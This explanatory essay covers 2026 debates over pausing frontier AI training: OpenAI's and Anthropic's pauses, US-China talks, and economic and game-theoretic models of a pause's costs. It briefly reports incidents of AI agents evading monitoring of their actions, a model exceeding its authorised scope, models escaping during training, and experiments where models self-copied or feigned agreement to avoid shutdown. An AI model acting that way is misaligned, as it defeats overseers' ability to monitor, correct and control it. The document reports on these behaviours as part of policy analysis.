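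The company used the 11 days well, but outsiders had to take its word for much of this. OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training three weeks earlier. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had described weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

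OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters relayed in late September. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is good evidence that a company will sometimes accept a commercial loss because of a safety test. But withholding a model protects the public only from the risks of its public use. An unreleased model can still escape during training, as the summer's incidents showed, and its developer can still use it to build the next one.

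Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January at the earliest, although no incident had prompted the delay. Pretraining is the long and expensive stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve the model's alignment. During the delay, it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security. It also held back the general release of some newer models. UA.News reports that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued and would recover part of the lost time.

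Nobody outside Anthropic can check those dates because, as Tech Trenches points out, outsiders never saw the original schedule and will not see the day pretraining starts. The delay is probably real, though, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. The pause affected future products but not current sales, and the same critic notes that Anthropic released two new models on 9 November, ten days before it listed.

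OpenAI itself decided when to resume after both of its training pauses, and Anthropic will decide in January whether its own security is good enough. None of the proposals that name a checker would leave such decisions entirely to the developer.

Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found that it had similar capabilities, according to Fortune. The American government can therefore stop companies from offering a model, but it has not used that power to stop them from training one.

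### Rivals and governments

The pauses of 2026 show that a leading company can stop part of its work for weeks and remain a leading company, but not that competitors would stop together. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's pause. OpenAI had not yet announced the pause, so Anthropic may not have known about it. Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, OpenAI would have had to tell its rivals, and they would have had to pause related work.

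OpenAI later said that its September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it often makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July that company heads increasingly agreed they might need to slow down, but that none thought it could do so alone. Musk did not expect research to slow at all, but he thought companies could choose to withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

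Competitors who agree to produce less may also break antitrust law, whatever their motives, and Alaga and Schuett named this as a main obstacle to their scheme. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination would need government support. According to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*, Altman took OpenAI's staff through three proposals in October that the industry had discussed, but he was likely to have great difficulty getting every frontier developer to agree on one.

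President Trump did not offer that support in September, when he called demands for guardrails a "SICK conspiracy" that would benefit only China, according to The Week's *Will we heed warnings and slow AI down?*. Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, described Amodei's essay as a "Cold War playbook" for AI. The description had some basis. Amodei wanted to coordinate with China on safety while restricting its access to advanced chips, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains. A Chinese official could reasonably see this as a request that China slow down and stay behind.

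After Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington in late September, the American and Chinese governments announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue, which was to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The channel could help if, for instance, an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power station and Beijing had to work out whether Washington had ordered the attack. The investor Stephen Wu said the channel's value would depend on what counts as an incident and who answers at each end.

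Neither the channel nor the dialogue commits either country to slow down. Before the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought Trump's confidence in the American lead made him more willing to hold such talks. But Chan considered an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

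## Whether development should be paused: arguments and replies

Opponents of a pause in AI development stress that an unnecessary one would delay AI's benefits and might let a rival get ahead, while supporters stress that a government that fails to pause when it should may not get another chance. Much of the argument, though, concerns what people would do with the time a pause would provide.

### Time for safety research

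The most common argument for a pause is that AI is improving faster than researchers can make it safe. NPR's *A roundtable on the rapid acceleration of AI* (2026) reported that the heads of leading companies said much the same in September 2026. A pause would keep capabilities from advancing while safety research continued.

How much a pause helps depends on how productive safety research is. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) distinguishes two sources of danger. "State hazard" comes from using a model of a given ability and builds up every month. "Step hazard" comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. A pause removes step hazard while it lasts, but state hazard continues. If safety researchers learn nothing useful in the meantime, the pause only adds months of exposure.

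Gan works through a scenario based on the AI Futures Project's judgements. At full speed, developers take 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts, with a 75% risk of losing control during that time. A regulator caps the risk at roughly 1% a month and limits the delay to 12 months so that no rival overtakes, which gives developers 30 months in total. Without new safety knowledge, the final model's risk would be 57 times the cap, so researchers have to halve it about 5.8 times. If a company devotes all its computing power to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, or about 17 months for all of them. Nobody has measured how productive this research would be, and if it were half as productive as assumed, it would take 34 months and the regulator could not meet both limits.

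Nora Belrose, who worked on interpretability at the research group EleutherAI, thinks a pause would make safety research less productive. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) she argues that researchers learn by trying methods on capable models and seeing what fails. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, they had no such models and worked on theory, philosophical argument and toy experiments. She also considers alignment and capability research almost inseparable, so a ban on one could stop the other.

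Her historical comparison is weaker now. A halt to new training runs would still leave researchers plenty to study, including models that can break into computer networks and often recognise when someone is testing them. Her argument may still be a good reason to pause later. Bostrom expects safety research to speed up sharply once a system reaches general human-level ability, because researchers can then test that system directly and use it as an assistant. He imagines weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, then diminishing returns. On those assumptions, a year's pause then would achieve more than a year's pause today. But waiting for that system depends on its developers being able to contain it while they study it, and in the summer of 2026 OpenAI failed to contain weaker ones.

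### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain, thinks people can make AI safe the way they made aeroplanes safe: "Sometimes something bad happens, and we fix it." He said this in a debate with Yoshua Bengio at the World Economic Forum in January 2025 (RCR Wireless, *AGI at Davos*, 2025). Bengio answered that nobody knows how to control machines as intelligent as people. He pointed to experiments in which models copied themselves or pretended to agree with users to avoid being shut down. Ng replied that once somebody demonstrates such behaviour, developers will control and stop it.

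Ng's method works for aeroplanes because engineers are still alive after a crash to study the wreckage and fix the design. After a permanent loss of control over AI, nobody could make the repair. A government can also end an unnecessary pause, so pausing keeps both options open.

However, deaths during a pause are irreversible too. Someone with terminal cancer may die during a year-long pause, and if AI would have produced a cure in that time, lifting the pause afterwards would not help them. The same reply applies to the argument that nobody has consented to the risk from AI, since patients have not consented to the delay either. So it matters how many people a pause would save and how many would die waiting.

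### Time for law and labour to catch up

A pause would give regulation time to catch up with AI, which is an ethical reason for one that does not depend on the risk of extinction. The European Commission proposed rules for hiring software in 2021, but employers will not have to follow them until December 2027, and developers release many generations of models in six years. In December 2025 the American senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on new data centres, partly to give democracy time to catch up with the technology. Unions could also use a pause to negotiate over automation before employers make their decisions.

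But a halt to training leaves every existing system in use. An employer could go on replacing translators with the models it already has. If Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are right that organisations take years to adopt an invention, most of the disruption from today's models is still to come, even if no one trains new ones. Legislators may also fail to pass laws during a pause. Danielle Kurtzleben, a correspondent on NPR's roundtable, warned that talk of regulation in Congress did not mean any law was coming soon.

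Workers can sometimes win limits on AI without a pause. Hollywood screenwriters went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and won a contract restricting how studios may use it. Few translators or call-centre workers have a union that strong. A pause would do more for them if a legislature required particular measures before lifting it, such as a working system of audits for hiring software. A moratorium on data centres might also do more than a halt to training, because companies use data centres both to train models and to run them for customers.

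### What a year's delay would cost

Suppose that AI, if it goes well, would end all ordinary deaths, and count only people now alive. Let *m* be the share of people who die each year and *p* the probability that AI kills everyone. If developers launch now, the expected share who survive is 1 − *p*. If they wait a year, a share *m* dies first, and the risk falls by some amount *d*. The two choices save equally many people when

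(1 − *m*)(1 − *p* + *d*) = 1 − *p*

which gives, very nearly,

*d* = *m*(1 − *p*)

About 0.73% of the world's population dies each year. (Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day gives a slightly higher rate.) If the risk *p* is 10%, then *d* is 0.0073 × 0.9, or about 0.66 percentage points. A year's pause is worthwhile on this count if it lowers the risk from 10% to below about 9.34%.

| Risk if developers launch now | Fall needed to justify a year's pause | Share of the risk that safety work must remove |
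|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.72 points | 72% |
| 10% | 0.66 points | 6.6% |
| 50% | 0.37 points | 0.7% |

The higher the risk, the easier it is to justify waiting, because fewer people would live to enjoy the benefits of an early launch and there is more risk to remove. If the risk is below about 0.7%, the benefits of a pause cannot outweigh the losses from delay, even if the pause makes AI perfectly safe. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is below that threshold, while Geoffrey Irving's 50% is far above it. People who disagree about a pause may therefore share the same values and differ only in their estimates of the risk.

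The assumption that AI would end all ordinary deaths is very optimistic. If AI would prevent only a share *f* of them, the break-even figure is roughly *f* × *m*(1 − *p*). With *p* at 10%, that comes to 0.33 points if AI prevents half of deaths and 0.07 points if it prevents a tenth. Only deaths that the paused systems alone would prevent count towards *f*, since a pause can exempt other systems. In November 2026 Dan Hendrycks proposed exempting narrow models such as AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins. According to Constantin (2026), in *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI*, he also complained that the leading laboratories other than Google assign very few people to healthcare because their revenue comes from coding. He said that some have one person working on healthcare, or nobody. A more general system might still find cures that no narrow one could, but his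 complaint is a reason to set *f* well below 1.

Counting future people changes the answer much more. If *n* people would later live for each person alive today, and their lives count equally, the required fall shrinks to *m*(1 − *p*)/(1 + *n*). With nine future people for each living one, it is 0.066 points. With the 10<sup>16</sup> future lives Bostrom used in 2013, it is less than a millionth of a point, and almost any pause that makes AI safer is justified. But a pause that made AI even slightly more dangerous, for instance by moving development to a careless country, would then do enormous expected harm.

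If a safe superintelligence would reduce other dangers, such as nuclear war, longtermists also have to consider the risk that accumulates from them during a pause. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily an AI risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity on these grounds. He also warned that even riskier gambles would be rational for selfish people who value their own survival, which is a reason not to leave the choice to company heads.

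### Wealth, longer lives and acceptable risk

The break-even rule leaves out economic growth, which the Stanford economist Charles Jones weighs against extinction in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest example, AI raises growth to 10% a year and carries a 1% risk of extinction each year. Houlden (2024) explains in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, a summary for non-economists, that society can switch the AI on for a time and then shut it down. The best moment to stop is when another year's growth is no longer worth the risk of extinction.

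Suppose that a year of life is now worth about six times a year's consumption, and that every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. (Economists call this log utility.) The best number of years, *T*, then satisfies

6 + 0.10*T* = 0.10/0.01

The left side is the value of a year of life after *T* years of growth, and the right side is the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. The two sides are equal at *T* = 40 years. By then consumption is 55 times as high, which Markus Academy (2023), a Princeton lecture series, compares to the growth of the last 2,000 years. The chance of extinction along the way is about one in three. Jones told SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, that he found this willingness to gamble surprising. But the result depends heavily on the yearly risk. If the risk were 2%, the right side would be 5, which is below the left side's starting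 value of 6, and the same society would never switch the AI on.

Most people probably gain less from each doubling of their consumption as they get richer. Economists use a number, γ, to describe how quickly the value of extra consumption shrinks, and it is 1 for log utility. With γ at 2, unlimited wealth would raise the value of a year of life only from six to seven times today's consumption, so it would justify at most a one-in-seven risk of death. For growth of 10% a year, the acceptable risk falls to 2% or less when γ is 2 or 3, according to Jones's (2025) lecture slides. But if AI also cut death rates in half, even a society with γ at 3 would accept a risk of about 25%, because extra years of life do not lose value as quickly as extra consumption does.

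Jones and Bostrom therefore agree on an important point, which is that longer lives can justify a large risk much more easily than greater wealth can. Bostrom's 2026 paper adds the question of timing. In his basic model the best delay in years is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*)/(*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)]

Here *p* is the risk at the start and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly death rate is *m*<sub>0</sub> before superintelligence and *m*<sub>1</sub> after a successful launch. Bostrom sets these at 1/40 and 1/1,400, to match remaining life expectancies of 40 and 1,400 years, respectively.

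If the risk starts at 50% and safety work removes a fifth of what remains each year, the formula gives a best delay of 7.3 years. If safety work removes 90% a year, the best delay is only 1.7 years, because the risk falls so quickly. If it removes 2% a year, the best choice in the model is to launch at once, because waiting reduces the risk too little to justify a delay. If the risk starts at 10% and falls by a fifth each year, the best delay is about five weeks.

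That last result comes largely from Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% a year, more than three times the actual rate. He chose it so that average remaining life would be 40 years, but a constant rate places many deaths in the next year that would actually happen decades later. In his model, a one-year pause is therefore justified only if it cuts a 10% risk by at least 2.2 percentage points, compared with the 0.66 points above. The model overstates the case against short pauses, though its total number of deaths over several decades is more realistic.

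Bostrom also argues that old and sick people should prefer an earlier launch than young and healthy people, because fewer of them would survive a delay, and that giving extra weight to the worst off shortens the best delay further. An ethics researcher might reply that poor people would benefit only if someone makes sure they receive the treatments. Bostrom sets aside most questions about how people would share the benefits.

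### Rivals who continue

The most common political objection to a pause is that rivals will carry on. John Liu of CNN, quoted in The Week, noted in September 2026 that China had given no indication it would match an American slowdown. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models the problem as a game between two countries. In his example, each country values survival at 1 and control over the future at 4. Catastrophe has a 10% chance if both pause, 20% if one advances, and 40% if both do. Developing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, for instance, they share control, and each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. The first number in each cell is country A's payoff and the second is country B's.

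| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **A continues** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Whatever B does, A gets more by continuing (3.2 instead of 2.5 if B pauses, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if B continues). B faces the same choice, so in this prisoner's dilemma both continue and get 1.0, although they would each get 2.5 if both paused.

Verification can change the result if each country can catch the other in time and restart its own programme. Let *q* be the chance of catching a cheat before it gains a decisive advantage. A caught cheat ends up in the race, with 1.0, and an undetected one gets 3.2. Complying is at least as good as cheating when

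2.5 ≥ 1.0*q* + 3.2(1 − *q*)

so *q* has to be at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. Inspectors do not have to be nearly perfect to make cheating unattractive. But a country that cheated anyway at that level of inspection would succeed about two times in three, so a government that wanted to prevent cheating, and not merely make it a bad bet, would need much stricter inspection.

Inspection also has to be cheap and fast enough. In Gan's example, each country gains 1.5 from mutual restraint and will not spend more than that on monitoring. Chips keep improving during the pause, so the time a cheating country would need to catch up with the leader falls from 12 months at the start to 5.7 months after two years. Inspectors have to work increasingly fast, and after 18.9 months monitoring costs more than the countries gain. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until month 31.8, and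 if it cost twice as much, the countries could never agree. Matching commitments to safety research, which make the pause itself safer, would extend the agreement from 18.9 months to about 25.

When rivals are nearly equal, the follower can catch up sooner. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement would work at the original cost of inspection. The AI Futures Project's plan has the United States and China pausing for five years, from 2035 to 2040. This plan would require much cheaper inspection or much stronger reasons to cooperate than in Gan's example.

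Gan chose these payoffs for illustration, and governments' beliefs about the danger can change the game. If both governments thought the risk of catastrophe was above 34% even when only one country advanced, the payoff for cheating on a partner that had paused would fall below 2.5. Each would then want to pause as long as it expected the other to. The dilemma would become a problem of trust, which is easier to solve, although a race would still be possible if either side expected one. Someone who expects superintelligence to kill everybody, including its builders, sees no benefit in winning the race.

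Whether the leading country could pause alone depends on how its rival makes progress. In Gan's scenario, the rival is six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress by copying the leader. If the leader stops, the rival soon has little left to copy and takes 12 months to catch up, which leaves room for a short unilateral pause. But slowing down late in development can be worse than doing nothing. A rule that makes companies do research with older models, similar in kind to Amodei's proposed waiting period, reduces the leader's own risk from 75% to 68% but raises the global risk from 80% to 87%, because an unrestrained rival catches up when both have very capable systems. These figures assume that the danger ends when the first country completes its development. Dropping that assumption raises the global risk under a two-year mutual pause from 7% to 79%.

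### A later jump in capability

If companies keep buying chips during a pause, they will have far more computing power when it ends. Belrose and Bostrom both fear that progress would then be dangerously fast. In Gan's scenario, computing power doubles every six months, and quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. A developer that resumed at full speed after a 12-month pause would need only 11.2 months to make the progress that would have taken 18 months without the pause. It would finish only about five months later than if it had never paused, and the most dangerous period would be more compressed.

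One reply is that a pause would also slow the production of chips. *yams's Shortform*, on LessWrong, argues that AI progress has greatly accelerated chip manufacturing, and that this makes the argument from stored-up computation almost indefensible. A pause would give investors less reason to pay for huge new training centres. But under proposals such as Hendrycks's, companies could still sell access to existing models, and they would need chips for that.

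Regulators could also prevent the jump directly by limiting speed after the pause. Gan calculates that a developer that started a year late could follow the original schedule with an eighth of its computing power, instead of the half it would once have needed. It could use much of the difference for safety research. Such limits would be politically difficult, because companies that had waited a year would be impatient to use their new chips, and a government would have to keep restraining them after announcing that the pause was over. New algorithms are even harder to hold back, because researchers could invent them during the pause and apply them all at once.

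### Entrenched incumbents

A halt at the current frontier might benefit the companies already there, since they could keep selling the best models while the law prevented newcomers from building better ones. When OpenAI and Anthropic backed the employees' letter on pacing, Mark Zuckerberg replied that superintelligence should not be "restricted to a few institutions", according to Semafor's *AI leaders back calls for US to pace tech development*. PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reported that analysts and former government evaluators thought the two companies seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules.

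But a general halt would also help companies that are behind. The leaders could not advance, while a follower could copy their methods and catch up, much as the rival country does in Gan's model. Customers would then have more suppliers, and the leaders would have to cut prices. Zuckerberg's company competes with both OpenAI and Anthropic, so his objection isn't disinterested either. The danger of entrenchment is greater when a rule stops most developers and exempts a few, as a pause with a national security exemption would. Bostrom fears that such a pause would push AI work into the military, with less public oversight.

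### Surveillance and a pause that never ends

At the New York Times' DealBook Summit in November 2026, Hendrycks proposed an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs, according to Constantin. During the pause, companies would make existing models more reliable and secure and help repair critical infrastructure. Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, objected that enforcing a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state".

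Hodak's objection is exaggerated at present for the largest training runs. These need thousands of chips, and inspectors can watch the buildings that house them without watching private citizens. But the objection gets stronger with time. If the computation needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, then after five years 13 H100 chips could do what now takes 3,200. That is fewer than the 16 that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would let people own without monitoring. Governments could slow this by banning research on more efficient methods, as the draft proposes, but they would then have to monitor what scientists study and publish. The objection is therefore serious for a pause that lasts decades, though weak for one of a year or two.

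Bostrom also fears a long pause. He compares people deciding whether to launch superintelligence to a swimmer who always finds a reason not to enter the cold water today. The people in charge may also tend to be healthy enough to prefer waiting, and their successors may prefer it too. A temporary pause could then become permanent without anyone choosing this.

Legislators can reduce the risk of a pause becoming permanent by setting an expiry date, so that it ends unless they vote to renew it. Scientists suspended some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 and allowed most of them to resume after the Asilomar conference the following year, once they had agreed on precautions. An expiry date conflicts with the aim of waiting until AI is safe, because the date may arrive first. Opponents of a pause cannot easily claim both that rivals will make it collapse and that the same pause will last forever.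 A voluntary pause is more likely to collapse, while a treaty with strict worldwide enforcement is more likely to become permanent, so a government has to decide which danger to guard against.

### Divisions among people who fear extinction

People disagree most sharply over what a short pause could achieve. Eliezer Yudkowsky did not sign the 2023 letter because he thought a six-month pause was far too short. In an article for *TIME* that March, he wrote that AI had taken more than 60 years to reach its present abilities and that making superhuman intelligence safe could take at least half as long. He wanted a worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies, and wanted countries to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike.

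Under the break-even rule, Yudkowsky puts *p* so high that the harm from delay hardly matters. At 99%, a year's pause has to lower the risk by only 0.007 percentage points to be worthwhile. He objects that a six-month pause would not lower it even that much, or would do so only in a way that distracted people from the ban they need. Belrose disagrees with him mainly about alignment research. She thinks it is going fairly well with present methods, so a long halt would interrupt the repeated building and testing that would make AI safer.

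Katja Grace's essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) argues that the AI safety community had assumed slowing down was impossible without examining the idea properly. Matuschak's notes on the essay, which share its title, highlight her contrast between the enormous ambition of people building AI and the timidity of those who might slow it. Grace also points out that societies have held back other valuable technologies, including nuclear energy, human cloning and geoengineering. These examples show that restraint is possible, but they are weaker evidence about AI, because no company expected to earn hundreds of billions of dollars from human cloning.

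In a November 2026 post, Grace expects badly designed regulation mostly to slow AI by accident, and she sees some value in the delay itself. Bostrom, by contrast, worries that a clumsy pause would add paperwork, hold up useful products and leave the real risks untouched. They could agree about what a bad law would do and still disagree about whether to oppose it. Her argument does not address Bostrom's other worry, that if a government pauses too early and nothing seems to come of it, people may refuse to pause again when it would matter more.

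Hendrycks's views have changed considerably since his Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction in 2023. At the summit he said he used to favour narrow technical rules, but companies had blocked them for years, so "a more blunt intervention" was now necessary. He also thought the American midterm elections had shown how strongly voters felt about AI, and that politicians could now discuss a pause openly. A well-designed safety law might be better than a pause in theory, but if companies can defeat every such law, a simple prohibition may be the best policy that legislators could pass and enforce.

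### Divisions within AI ethics

Some AI ethics researchers think calls for a pause add to the hype about AI. They argue that a call to stop training more powerful models implies that such models are close and would be extraordinarily powerful, which is also what companies tell investors. They also argue that a pause would do nothing about present harms. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their *Stochastic Parrots* co-authors rejected the 2023 letter largely for these reasons.

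Others can support a pause as a check on corporate power without believing that extinction is near. Companies now decide how fast the technology advances, and everyone else has to adapt. A legislature that stopped them would establish that the pace of development is a public decision. Laura Weidinger's objection to a "mindless race" without assurances on governance lends some support to this argument. Sanders combines the two concerns. NPR's *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat* (2026) reports that at a meeting in Washington in September 2026, he warned that AI could escape human control, and Steve Bannon, a Trump supporter who agrees with him about very little, attacked the arrogance of the people building it.

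These two positions tend to concern different pauses, so they conflict less than they seem to. When a company stops its own training for a few weeks and announces that it has acted responsibly, it keeps all its power and may improve its reputation. The critics' complaint about hype is fair in that case. A legislature that imposed a pause could require companies to disclose their training data, improve conditions for data workers and pass bias audits before they resumed. Bender, Gebru and their co-authors could consistently support that kind of pause, since they wrote in 2023 that regulation should change the decisions behind the race.
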